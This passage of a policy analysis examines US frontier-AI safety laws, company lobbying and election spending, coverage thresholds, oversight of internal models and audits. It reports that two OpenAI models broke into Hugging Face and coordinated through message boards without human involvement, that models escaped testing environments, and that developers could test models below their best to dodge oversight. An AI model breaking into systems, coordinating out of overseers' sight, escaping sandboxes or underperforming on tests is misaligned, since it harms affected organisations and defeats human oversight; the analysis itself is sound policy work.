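California tried again in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. It requires AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must generally report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025).

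SB 53 resembles the scheme Anthropic outlined in July 2024. Companies write their own plans, the state requires them to be honest about those plans, and the usual deadline for reporting an incident is the 15 days Anthropic had requested. But Anthropic had also offered that companies would bear more liability after a catastrophe in exchange for lighter rules before harm occurred. Politico notes that the California and New York laws avoid new legal liability, so companies got the lighter rules without the main concession Anthropic had offered in return.

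An earlier version of SB 53 also required third-party audits. Technology companies argued that these were too burdensome, and lawmakers removed them in early September 2025. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, writing that it would have preferred a federal law but that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for one. It later described the law's requirements as ones that "responsible labs already voluntarily follow", so the law probably added little burden for Anthropic. It argued that the law would stop any company from quietly abandoning those practices as competition intensified.

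OpenAI lobbied against SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company's 2025 letter to Newsom, in which OpenAI said large firms could absorb the costs of compliance but "early-stage teams often cannot". The final law's revenue threshold excludes nearly all such teams.

New York followed with the RAISE Act, but sources disagree about whether it requires audits. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the state first passed an audit requirement, then quietly removed it during months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also reports that New York doesn't require independent audits. The Springfield Business Journal, however, describes a single audit when a developer becomes large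 enough for the law to cover it. On either account, New York doesn't require yearly audits.

Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Politico that OpenAI had consistently worked to weaken SB 1047 and SB 53, and had weakened the RAISE Act by pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to match California's law. Calvin is an opponent with a grievance, since OpenAI subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53, but the company's own account of its strategy is similar. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told Politico that OpenAI had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the governors. He thought both states were going to regulate AI anyway, and that only "what kind" of regulation was undecided.

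Lehane calls the strategy "reverse federalism". If enough large states pass nearly identical laws, they create a national standard that Congress can later adopt. He modelled it on the technology industry's lobbying on data privacy, which secured near-identical laws across the country. Many privacy advocates saw those laws as gifts to the industry, mainly because people could not sue under them.

### Illinois and the first mandatory audits

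OpenAI endorsed Illinois Senate Bill 315, which requires annual audits. Calvin had expected the company to ask Illinois to leave audits out, as it would have done if it had wanted only to copy the weakest acceptable law from state to state. He told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised. He thought the endorsement looked like a deliberate reset after an approach that had been "extremely reactive and haphazard".

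Anthropic also supported the bill, which passed the Illinois House unanimously and drew only five votes against in the Senate, all from Republicans, according to the Daily Herald. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Large frontier developers must hire independent auditors from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the law includes detailed rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. Developers must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and send monthly updates to those who use it.

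Other technology companies were less welcoming. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards or certification. The objection has some merit, since an auditor with no agreed standard can be arbitrary or lenient. But SB 315 requires less judgement than TechNet implied, because the audit is procedural and checks a company against its own published framework. A company with a modest framework could therefore pass easily.

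In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), published on 15 July, Lehane set out OpenAI's position on state laws. He listed three core elements of such a law: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits. He also warned states against "mission creep" and argued that they should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, which federal experts could do better. OpenAI thus accepted that a state could make it hire someone to check its compliance, but wanted model testing to stay with the federal government.

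### Before and after the Hugging Face intrusion

Two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to find information about an internal evaluation. Staff later revealed that the models had coordinated through message boards without human involvement. Comparing OpenAI's statements from before and after the incident is a rough test of whether a frightening event changes what a company will accept.

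On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, the law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout. On 9 September, it called for mandatory national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned.

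OpenAI had proposed mandatory evaluation before the word "mandatory" attracted headlines. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the centrepiece of the company's June blueprint was a required evaluation before release, by an evaluator that could not block the release. Lehane's September post refers back to that blueprint and does not add a power to block. OpenAI had also endorsed the Illinois audits in May, two months before the intrusion.

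Some of the September requests went further. OpenAI now wanted a legal duty to monitor models for misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues an objective in ways that violate human intentions or established limits. It wanted companies to notify any organisation if their models broke into its protected systems during development or testing. It also asked governments to agree on when AI development should slow or stop.

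OpenAI had also become more open to state regulation. In July Lehane had told states to leave technical reviews to federal experts. In September he still preferred federal rules for technical assessments, but he backed California's SB 813 because Congress had not acted. The bill provides a way to designate independent organisations that can assess AI risks. OpenAI endorsed three other California bills the same day. AB 1405 sets standards for AI auditors, SB 1119 protects children who use companion chatbots, and AB 1864 requires companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills.

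Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 that Wednesday, the day of OpenAI's announcement, according to CIO Dive. All four bills had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's support came too late to affect the votes and probably did little to persuade the governor to sign those two. Neither law directly requires much of developers. According to Gizmodo, SB 813 creates a commission to write voluntary safety standards, and AB 1405 creates a registry where people can check an auditor's credentials. Together they could still supply some of the standards that TechNet had found missing in Illinois.

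OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act is better evidence of a change, because that bill was still before Congress. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes it as a bipartisan House proposal that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. News of OpenAI's backing came on 15 September.

The intrusion may be one reason for these changes. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) linked the September request to OpenAI's rogue agents. The request's content supports this link, since the proposed duty to notify organisations fits what had happened to Hugging Face almost exactly.

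OpenAI gave a different reason, the recent jump in what its models could do. In August it had found that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and it paused some internal work until it had better security. This reason overlaps with the first, because the intrusion also demonstrated new capabilities.

A less flattering possibility is that OpenAI wanted its competitors to face the same expense and delays that it already faced. It said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Fortune that compulsory safeguards would burden smaller developers and could create a regulatory moat, though he added that the protections might be needed anyway. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* observed that well-resourced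 frontier developers already did everything on OpenAI's list. But OpenAI asked for federal rules that would cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, so this theory explains competition among those laboratories better than it explains an attempt to burden smaller developers.

OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation with regulators and investors, and it may have wanted to influence laws that were coming anyway. The week of its announcement, Florida's attorney general proposed criminal sanctions for AI companies, including a power to suspend their operations in the state. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not commented on the proposal.

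One company and one incident are not enough to separate these causes cleanly. OpenAI had accepted mandatory testing and yearly audits before the intrusion, so the intrusion cannot explain why it accepted them. The intrusion probably explains the new duties to monitor models and notify victims, and some of the urgency. It did not lead OpenAI to ask for a regulator that could stop its releases.

### Election spending

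While companies were endorsing bills, some of their leaders and investors were spending money to elect or defeat the legislators who wrote them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to groups connected with the industry before the 2026 midterm elections. Much of the money went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates.

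Leading the Future, one of the two dominant, rival networks of AI super PACs, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The network and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

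Public First, on the other side, wants stronger safeguards. Its associated nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic has given the nonprofit $40 million, half of it in July, on condition that none of the money is used to influence a candidate's election. However, a group that receives $40 million for public education can keep more of its other money for campaigns. Amodei personally gave the Public First network $1 million, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

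AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to the writer Molly White's tracker. The crypto industry spent about $170 million (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York City in June. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's analysis of federal records puts the two networks' combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his side, but Leading the Future didn't get a winner who opposed regulation, since Micah Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

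In September, Lehane listed the RAISE Act among the laws that OpenAI had supported. Three months earlier, a network partly funded by OpenAI's president, Brockman, had spent millions to keep Bores, who co-wrote the act, out of Congress. Brockman used his own money, not the company's, and someone could accept the final act while fearing what Bores would propose in Washington. Still, legislators would have learned that they could face a multimillion-dollar campaign if they sponsored a strict AI bill, whatever OpenAI's policy staff said about the law afterwards.

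That threat may now be weaker. Both networks avoided most competitive races in the autumn. Just before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest AI spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million when the campaign ended.

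Google and Meta concentrated on California. Politico reported that super PACs they backed had spent $10.7 million on ten state legislative races by May. CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026) found that the two companies and other technology interests supplied at least 20% of all contributions to outside groups active in the state's legislative races. These companies have many interests in Sacramento besides frontier AI, so it is impossible to tell from the totals how much of the money related to safety laws.

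### Which provisions companies fight

The table groups the main provisions by what they would have made companies do.

| Provision | How companies responded | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Anthropic endorsed SB 53; OpenAI lobbied against it, then backed it | Law in California, New York and Illinois |
| Undergo audits of compliance | Technology companies resisted in California and TechNet objected in Illinois; OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois version | Removed from SB 53, removed or reduced in New York, law in Illinois |
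| Follow standards from a new state office | Anthropic asked California to abolish the office; OpenAI opposed state regulation of frontier models | Removed from SB 1047 before the veto |
| Face a lawsuit over an inadequate safety plan before any harm | Anthropic asked for narrow exceptions only | Narrowed in SB 1047 before the veto |
| Admit outside evaluators into the development process | OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act | Not law |

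Companies have resisted least when rules let them write their own safety standards, and most when someone else would write the standard and could punish them for missing it before anything had gone wrong. Compliance costs explain this pattern less well. Yearly audits cost more than publishing a framework, yet OpenAI and Anthropic accepted them in Illinois, where the auditors apply each company's own framework. SB 1047 also required audits, but a state agency would have set binding requirements for the auditors, and Anthropic singled out that arrangement as a concern.

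Companies have also become more willing to accept audits. They helped remove audit requirements from one law in 2025, but two of the largest developers supported them in another the next year, so legislators would have been wrong to treat the industry's first answer as final. A company's opposition to a provision may depend on how unfamiliar the provision is and whether the company already has the staff and systems to comply.

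The public record probably understates how much companies resist. OpenAI's and Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 are public, but the talks that cut back New York's audits were largely private. Trade groups can voice objections for companies that would rather not sign them. And a bill that reaches a governor's desk has usually lost the provisions its opponents disliked most, so a company that spent months working to weaken it can truthfully say that it supported the final law.

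## Which companies, models and risks should be covered

The state laws on frontier AI apply only to developers above a certain threshold, and a national overseer would need a threshold too. Lawmakers can base it on the amount of computing used to build a model, the size of the company, or what the model can do. Their initial decision about whom to cover tends to last. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, lists which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

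### The lines on offer

SB 53 bases developers' duties on training compute and revenue. According to the National Law Review, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties apply to frontier developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a developer that meets only the compute test has to publish a high-level transparency report.

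Anthropic also uses both measures, but a developer has duties only if it meets both. It must build models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Google considers a count of operations both too broad and too narrow as a measure of risk. It would still start at 10²⁶ operations, because other rules already use that figure, but would promptly replace it with a test of capability. Hassabis gives no number, but in his plan a model becomes "Frontier-class" when it scores high enough on a set of benchmarks (standardised tests) that the standards body chooses and updates.

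| Rule | Training compute | Company size | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than $500 million in revenue, for the heaviest duties | Not used |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research | Perhaps later |
| Google's FARO | 10²⁶ FLOP at first | Not used | Later: real help with cyberattacks, or expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
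| Hassabis's standards body | Not used | Not used | Benchmarks that the body updates |
| SAFA | Not reported | Not reported | Benchmarks that SAFA would write |

Four hypothetical developers illustrate how these thresholds apply. A large company earns $30 billion a year from AI and used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train its best model. A start-up earns $40 million, spends $300 million a year on research, and used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a model that specialises in biology. An open-weight laboratory earns $100 million, spends $700 million on research, and used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a model that is fluent in many languages but mediocre at science. A foreign company earns $3 billion from AI, used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and publishes neither figure. Every model except the open-weight one could give novices expert-level help in making a pathogen.

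| Developer | Over 10²⁵ FLOP? | Over 10²⁶ FLOP? | Over Anthropic's size line? | Dangerously capable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Open-weight laboratory | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Foreign company | Yes, if anyone can find out | No | Yes, if anyone can find out | Yes |

Google's starting threshold would cover only the open-weight laboratory, whose model is the only harmless one. Anthropic's rule would cover the giant and the foreign company but miss the start-up. A good capability test would identify all three dangerous models, but someone would have to run it on all four. Real developers will seldom fit a compute rule this poorly, though Anthropic's own models come close.

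### What a compute line misses

California's law requires the state's Department of Technology, when it reviews the law's definitions each year, to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A test based on compute meets the first two criteria well but the third less well, because most developers keep secret how much compute they use.

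Anthropic recently became a little less secretive about training compute. On 4 December, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the figure was far lower in many cases.

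A threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore exclude most of a leading developer's models for the year, though it might still cover the developer. In a LessWrong discussion of the disclosure, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), one commenter pointed out that it refers only to "most" models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded 10²⁶. Under SB 53, one such model would make Anthropic a frontier developer, but the duties attached to each frontier model would not apply to the smaller ones. The disclosure also doesn't show that a threshold of 10²⁵ is low enough, since "far lower" could mean above or below 10²⁵.

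A fixed threshold also goes wrong in two ways over time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a dangerous ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and soon fall below Anthropic's threshold too. Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, so more companies cross the threshold with models that would no longer be considered frontier. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes this second effect as a reason for the annual review in SB 53.

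David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has centred his case against Anthropic on the second effect. In October he wrote that a bill drafted by the company, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). On 30 November he added that the threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). By Kaplan's figures, published four days later, the gap is less than tenfold for most of the year's Claude models, so Sacks overstated it for at least one frontier company.

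His argument about cost is stronger. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. Many start-ups can raise that much. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations alone would cover them, which is why Anthropic's June framework adds a size test. If the bill keeps that test, a start-up is exempt, however much computing it uses, until it earns $500 million from AI or spends $1 billion a year on research.

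Modified models cause another problem. Orrick notes that California's count of training operations includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which are ways of training a finished model further. If a company downloads an open-weight model made with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 6 × 10²⁴ of its own, the total is 1.01 × 10²⁶. On a literal reading, that company has produced a frontier model after doing 6% of the training, while the original developer remains below the 10²⁶ threshold.

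### What company size misses

A threshold based on company size is easier for outsiders to check, especially when a company publishes accounts, and it exempts the developers least able to pay for compliance. But a model can be dangerous even if its developer has little revenue. Anthropic's rule would exempt the hypothetical start-up described above, whose model could help someone make a pathogen, until the company grew.

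Anthropic's spending test is meant to cover developers that spend heavily before they sell anything. At $1 billion a year, it would still miss the hypothetical open-weight laboratory, which has little revenue to count because it gives its model away. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that sets no compute threshold and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. These lower thresholds would cover both the start-up and the laboratory, but probably also many companies with no dangerous model.

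The proposals also differ in which revenue they count. SB 53 counts everything a company and its affiliates earn, so a supermarket chain that trained one very large model would have the same duties as Google. Anthropic would count only revenue from AI. That is fairer to the supermarket but harder to verify, because a company that puts AI into a search engine or an office program has to decide how much of that product's revenue comes from the AI. Anthropic would raise its $500 million threshold with inflation, but AI revenue has lately grown much faster than prices, so more companies could cross the threshold over time. This gives some support to Sacks's "eventually", even with the size test.

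### What a capability test misses

A capability test measures something much closer to the danger, and Google, Hassabis and Anthropic all expect to rely on one eventually. But a developer learns the result only after it has paid for the training, and perhaps after it has begun to use the model. Every developer near the threshold would also have to take the test to find out whether it was exempt.

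Test scores also depend on how the model is tested. Hassabis wants the body to write its own secret tests so that developers cannot train a model to pass them, which guards against scores that are too high. But a company that wants to avoid oversight has an incentive to score low. It could keep a model just below the threshold for oversight by testing it without the tools and extra training that bring out its best work. Test conditions matter even when the tester is honest. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so a score with the safeguards on would reveal little about what people could do with it.

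Google and Hassabis also mean different things by capability. Google's standard would depend on whether a model can really help with an attack, which does not change when a better model appears. Hassabis would update his thresholds "to keep pace with evolving AI capabilities". If the body raises the bar whenever the best models improve, a model that needed testing last year may be exempt this year, although it can give a terrorist as much help as before. A trailing developer might then never be covered. Under Google's standard, trailing developers would come into scope as they caught up, so the body would be much larger in the long run. Companies that praise both plans for exempting small developers should say which kind of exemption they mean.

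Kaplan and his counterpart at OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki, have discussed pretraining loss, a measure that falls between compute and capability. It records how badly a model predicts text during the first stage of training. Researchers often convert it to perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.4, meaning the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, the same as in a choice among 7.4 equally likely options. A loss of 1.9 gives a perplexity of 6.7.

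In November Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a limit on the number of operations, such a limit would apply to a developer that had learned to do more with less computing. But Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without changing its loss.

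Every measure fails in some cases, so a sensible rule would use more than one. Companies above a low compute threshold could take a short capability test, and the result could determine which of them face the full duties. The invented start-up would pay for a test instead of a compliance department. None of the published plans quite does this, because Google would replace its compute threshold once it had a capability standard, and Anthropic would cover only companies that are also large. The plans also differ in how quickly mistakes could be corrected. Hassabis suggests revising the tests every quarter, and Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria at least yearly. California's department can only recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature passes them.

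### The dispute over open-weight and smaller developers

Meta complicates any argument about small developers, because it is one of the largest companies in the world and has returned to releasing open-weight models. In August it released the weights of Muse Glimmer and promised to do the same for a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Axios described the two as the largest American open models. Zuckerberg told Axios that he worried more about centralisation than about "any of the specific risks others are talking about". If centralisation is the main danger, an overseer that slows the release of open models increases it.

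This argument works better for some dangers than for others. A company that gets a powerful model can use it to find and repair holes in its own software, so wide access helps defenders as well as attackers, but a city cannot protect itself from a new pathogen in the same way. Anthropic's framework notes that stockpiles, disease surveillance and hardened infrastructure take years to build and that nobody can set them up during a crisis. Even in software, wide access may help attackers more than defenders. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere and a critic of the leading developers' plans, writes that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are improving.

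Gomez made that remark in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published in September, which accuses the leading developers of forming a cartel. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the people who would write them. He told The Canadian Press in *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be in charge of ensuring that AI is safe. An exemption would not resolve his objection, because Cohere sells to banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries, which may ask for a standard whether or not the law requires one.

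Gomez offers two precedents. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission needed bond ratings for its capital rules and gave official status to three rating firms, without publishing how others could qualify. Twenty-five years later, he writes, there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In 1985 European car makers won an exemption from competition law by arguing that cars were complex and critical to safety, so manufacturers should control who sold and serviced them.

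The rating firms are a good warning about licensing AI auditors, because the companies they graded paid them, but they are a weaker guide to which developers an overseer should cover. The secret criteria kept competitors out of a profitable business, whereas Hassabis would let any organisation earn the frontier label by meeting the benchmarks and would put open-source representatives on the board. The car makers are a closer comparison, since they used a real safety concern to get control over other companies. Gomez, like everyone else in this dispute, also has a business to protect.

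SAFA, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, seems likely to exclude many of the developers who complain about it from its first evaluations. 李 reported, citing The Information, that the founders did not expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers in that round. SAFA could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry still feared that it would create a new barrier to entry, mainly because open-weight developers would find it hard to help write the standards.

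Those developers would avoid the early costs but would also be absent while others settled the rules, which could hurt them more than the costs would have. A body made up of companies that run models on their own servers may write standards that assume a developer can monitor its users, cut off an abusive account or fix a model after release. An open-weight developer has no such control over downloaded copies, so if it joined later, it might have to meet a standard that no open model could satisfy.

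The plan is also hard to defend on safety grounds, unless the open models are well behind. Nobody can recall an open model, so checking it before release matters more than it does for a closed one. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the exception for models that are well behind will not last as long. If a company can reach the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, more developers can do the same, and the original LessWrong post raised the concern that unmonitored computing clusters may already be large enough.

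Varying the duties is a better answer to the fixed cost of compliance, which weighs most on small companies. SB 53 does this by requiring a lighter report from developers below $500 million. California may go further. In November an official report for the state recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set those standards itself. A universal baseline would end the argument about which companies are exempt, but a start-up would have good reason to ask how much it costs to meet before agreeing to it.

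### Which dangers count

Google's body would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's four categories leave out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons but include loss of control and automated AI research, neither of which needs a human attacker. Hassabis wants tests for cyberattacks and biological threats, as well as for deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails. SB 53 defines catastrophe by size, as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

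These lists determine what an overseer looks for. A test for cyberattack skill measures what a model can do when asked, but doesn't show whether it would attack without being asked, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. Google's standard would cover such a model because of its skill, but no item on Google's list would require anyone to study its conduct. Anthropic would make developers report a model that deceived them to get around their controls, if the deception materially raised the risk of catastrophe and occurred outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

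A short list of risks has advantages. Governments already have weapons experts who can say what would help an attacker, whereas researchers still disagree about how to measure a tendency to deceive. Anthropic chose its four categories because the harm would be severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term, and it expects the list to change. Loss of control meets those conditions at least as well as radiological weapons do. After the summer's incidents, the only apparent reason for a frontier safety body to leave it out is that it is harder to test.

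Both companies leave out the harms that most people are likely to experience. Google would handle fraud, discrimination, copyright and the effects of chatbots mainly through existing law. In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (2026), Gregory Gondwe, who teaches journalism at the University of Alabama, objects to that division. He argues that by treating some harms as exceptional and others as familiar, Google is "helping define what counts as an AI problem".

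His main argument is that courts usually need a specific act, a person it injured and someone responsible, and many harms from AI do not come in that form. For example, a local newspaper loses readers and advertising income because chatbots summarise its reporting, although nobody has copied an article. Or an employer uses software to rank applicants, assign shifts and recommend dismissals, and each decision looks minor while the balance of power in the workplace changes. By the time anyone notices the pattern, the system may be too embedded to remove.

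Gondwe is right that existing law handles such cases badly, but he somewhat understates what Google offers. The same paper proposes new federal mandates on how chatbots treat children, including a ban on gamified rewards, and compulsory watermarks on AI-generated content. Adding workplace harms to FARO's list would do little for the worker, because FARO would examine a model before release, and the harm comes from what an employer does with it over the following years. Gondwe's remedies, such as a right to appeal automated decisions and collective bargaining for creators, require different laws and enforcers.

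His point about attention is harder to dismiss. Legislators have limited time, so a company that persuades them to spend it on pathogens leaves them less time for shift scheduling. The criticism applies equally to Anthropic's obligations for developers, which cover only catastrophic risks. Gondwe also notes that Google wants other governments to accept FARO's approval without testing a model again. A country worried about how a model performs in its own languages would then be relying on a body that had not tested this.

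### Models that stay inside the company

Most of these proposals take effect when a company is about to release a model. Companies can use a model for months before then, or never release it. Kaplan's charts included three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 noted that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the most capable Claude model on sale. OpenAI has also disclosed an unreleased model from November. A release rule would therefore not yet cover the most capable models in existence.

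Whether oversight needs to begin before a model's release depends on which risks it covers. The risk that a criminal will ask a model for help with a weapon mostly begins when people outside the company can use the model, or when someone steals it. But a model can escape its developer's control while it is still inside the company. The Hugging Face intrusion began in an internal evaluation, and the announcement of California's recommendations referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. Automated research also happens almost entirely inside the company. A body that covers Google's list of risks therefore has some justification for waiting until release, but one that covers Anthropic's list needs to start earlier.

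The researchers most worried about this stage fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human input. Each new model could speed up work on the next, and a company might go through several generations before the public saw one. Kaplan writes that, given the uncertainty about alignment, developers must not allow this to happen without human oversight.

Some arguments favor exempting internal models from outside oversight. A company's own staff are fewer and easier to supervise than the public, and a laboratory trains far more experimental models than any outsider could review. Inspectors would also see the methods that companies most want to keep from each other. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of automated research by the evaluator METR, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the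 evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about the risk, so outside review can be useful even though secrecy makes it harder.

Anthropic's framework covers more of what companies do with models internally than the other companies' plans do. Its definition of catastrophic risk, modelled on California's, includes harm from developing, storing or using a model as well as from deploying it. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months covering any internal model "substantially riskier" than those on sale, and the independent evaluator would have access to the most capable models. But the developer would decide which models were substantially riskier, and the six-month interval is long enough that a company could report in July and put models like Anthropic's last three to work before its next report in January. The framework would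 also let an agency prohibit further deployment, but it doesn't specify whether that includes deployment inside the company.

The only part of Google's plan that covers internal models would require each developer to explain in its framework how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering, and an auditor could check that it did. Google's attestation would otherwise happen only before a release, like Hassabis's review and the testing in OpenAI's blueprint. OpenAI has since asked for a legal duty to monitor models during training and evaluation. Zuckerberg, who opposes delaying releases, would give the government partly trained models, earlier than any of the tests his rivals propose.

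Any rule for this stage needs facts that only the developer has. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes publishing how much of its AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It plans to have outside evaluators verify the figures. An overseer could use the same measures to decide when internal use is risky enough to need approval, though Anthropic proposed them to inform the public.

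California's November recommendations call for independent testing during training, development and deployment, and for the state to have the power to cap recursive self-improvement. On 8 December Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill, SB 27, that would turn part of this into law from April 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

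SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that these developers could devote to frontier research. It would also impose a waiting period after each change to a frontier model's weights, during which the developer could not use the model to automate frontier research. The developer could still train and evaluate the model, use it for safety and security work, and serve it to customers during that time.

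## What auditors check, what they may see and who pays them

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all accept that a developer under an overseer will have to let outsiders examine its work, and Illinois will require such examinations from 2028. The companies disagree about how much the outsiders should see and who should read their findings.

### The question an auditor has to answer

Suppose a developer promises in its published framework that experts will spend 200 hours trying to get weapons advice out of each new model, and that it will release the model only if fewer than 5% of attempts succeed. A procedural auditor reads the testers' time records, counts their successes and checks who approved the release. If the testers worked 200 hours and succeeded in 12 of 300 attempts, or 4%, the developer passes the audit.

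A substantive auditor has to decide whether 5% was a sensible limit. If each attempt has an independent 4% chance of success, someone who tries 50 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.96⁵⁰).

Google would start with yearly procedural audits and move to substantive ones after FARO, its proposed regulatory organisation, has adopted technical standards, but Google gives no date for the change. It suggests established audit firms could do the early work. These firms are a reasonable choice for comparing a company's records with its rules, but they would need biologists and security researchers to tell them whether a 5% limit was safe.

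Google is right that the standards do not exist yet, which is its reason for waiting. In a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology points out that experts have not agreed on how to measure loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

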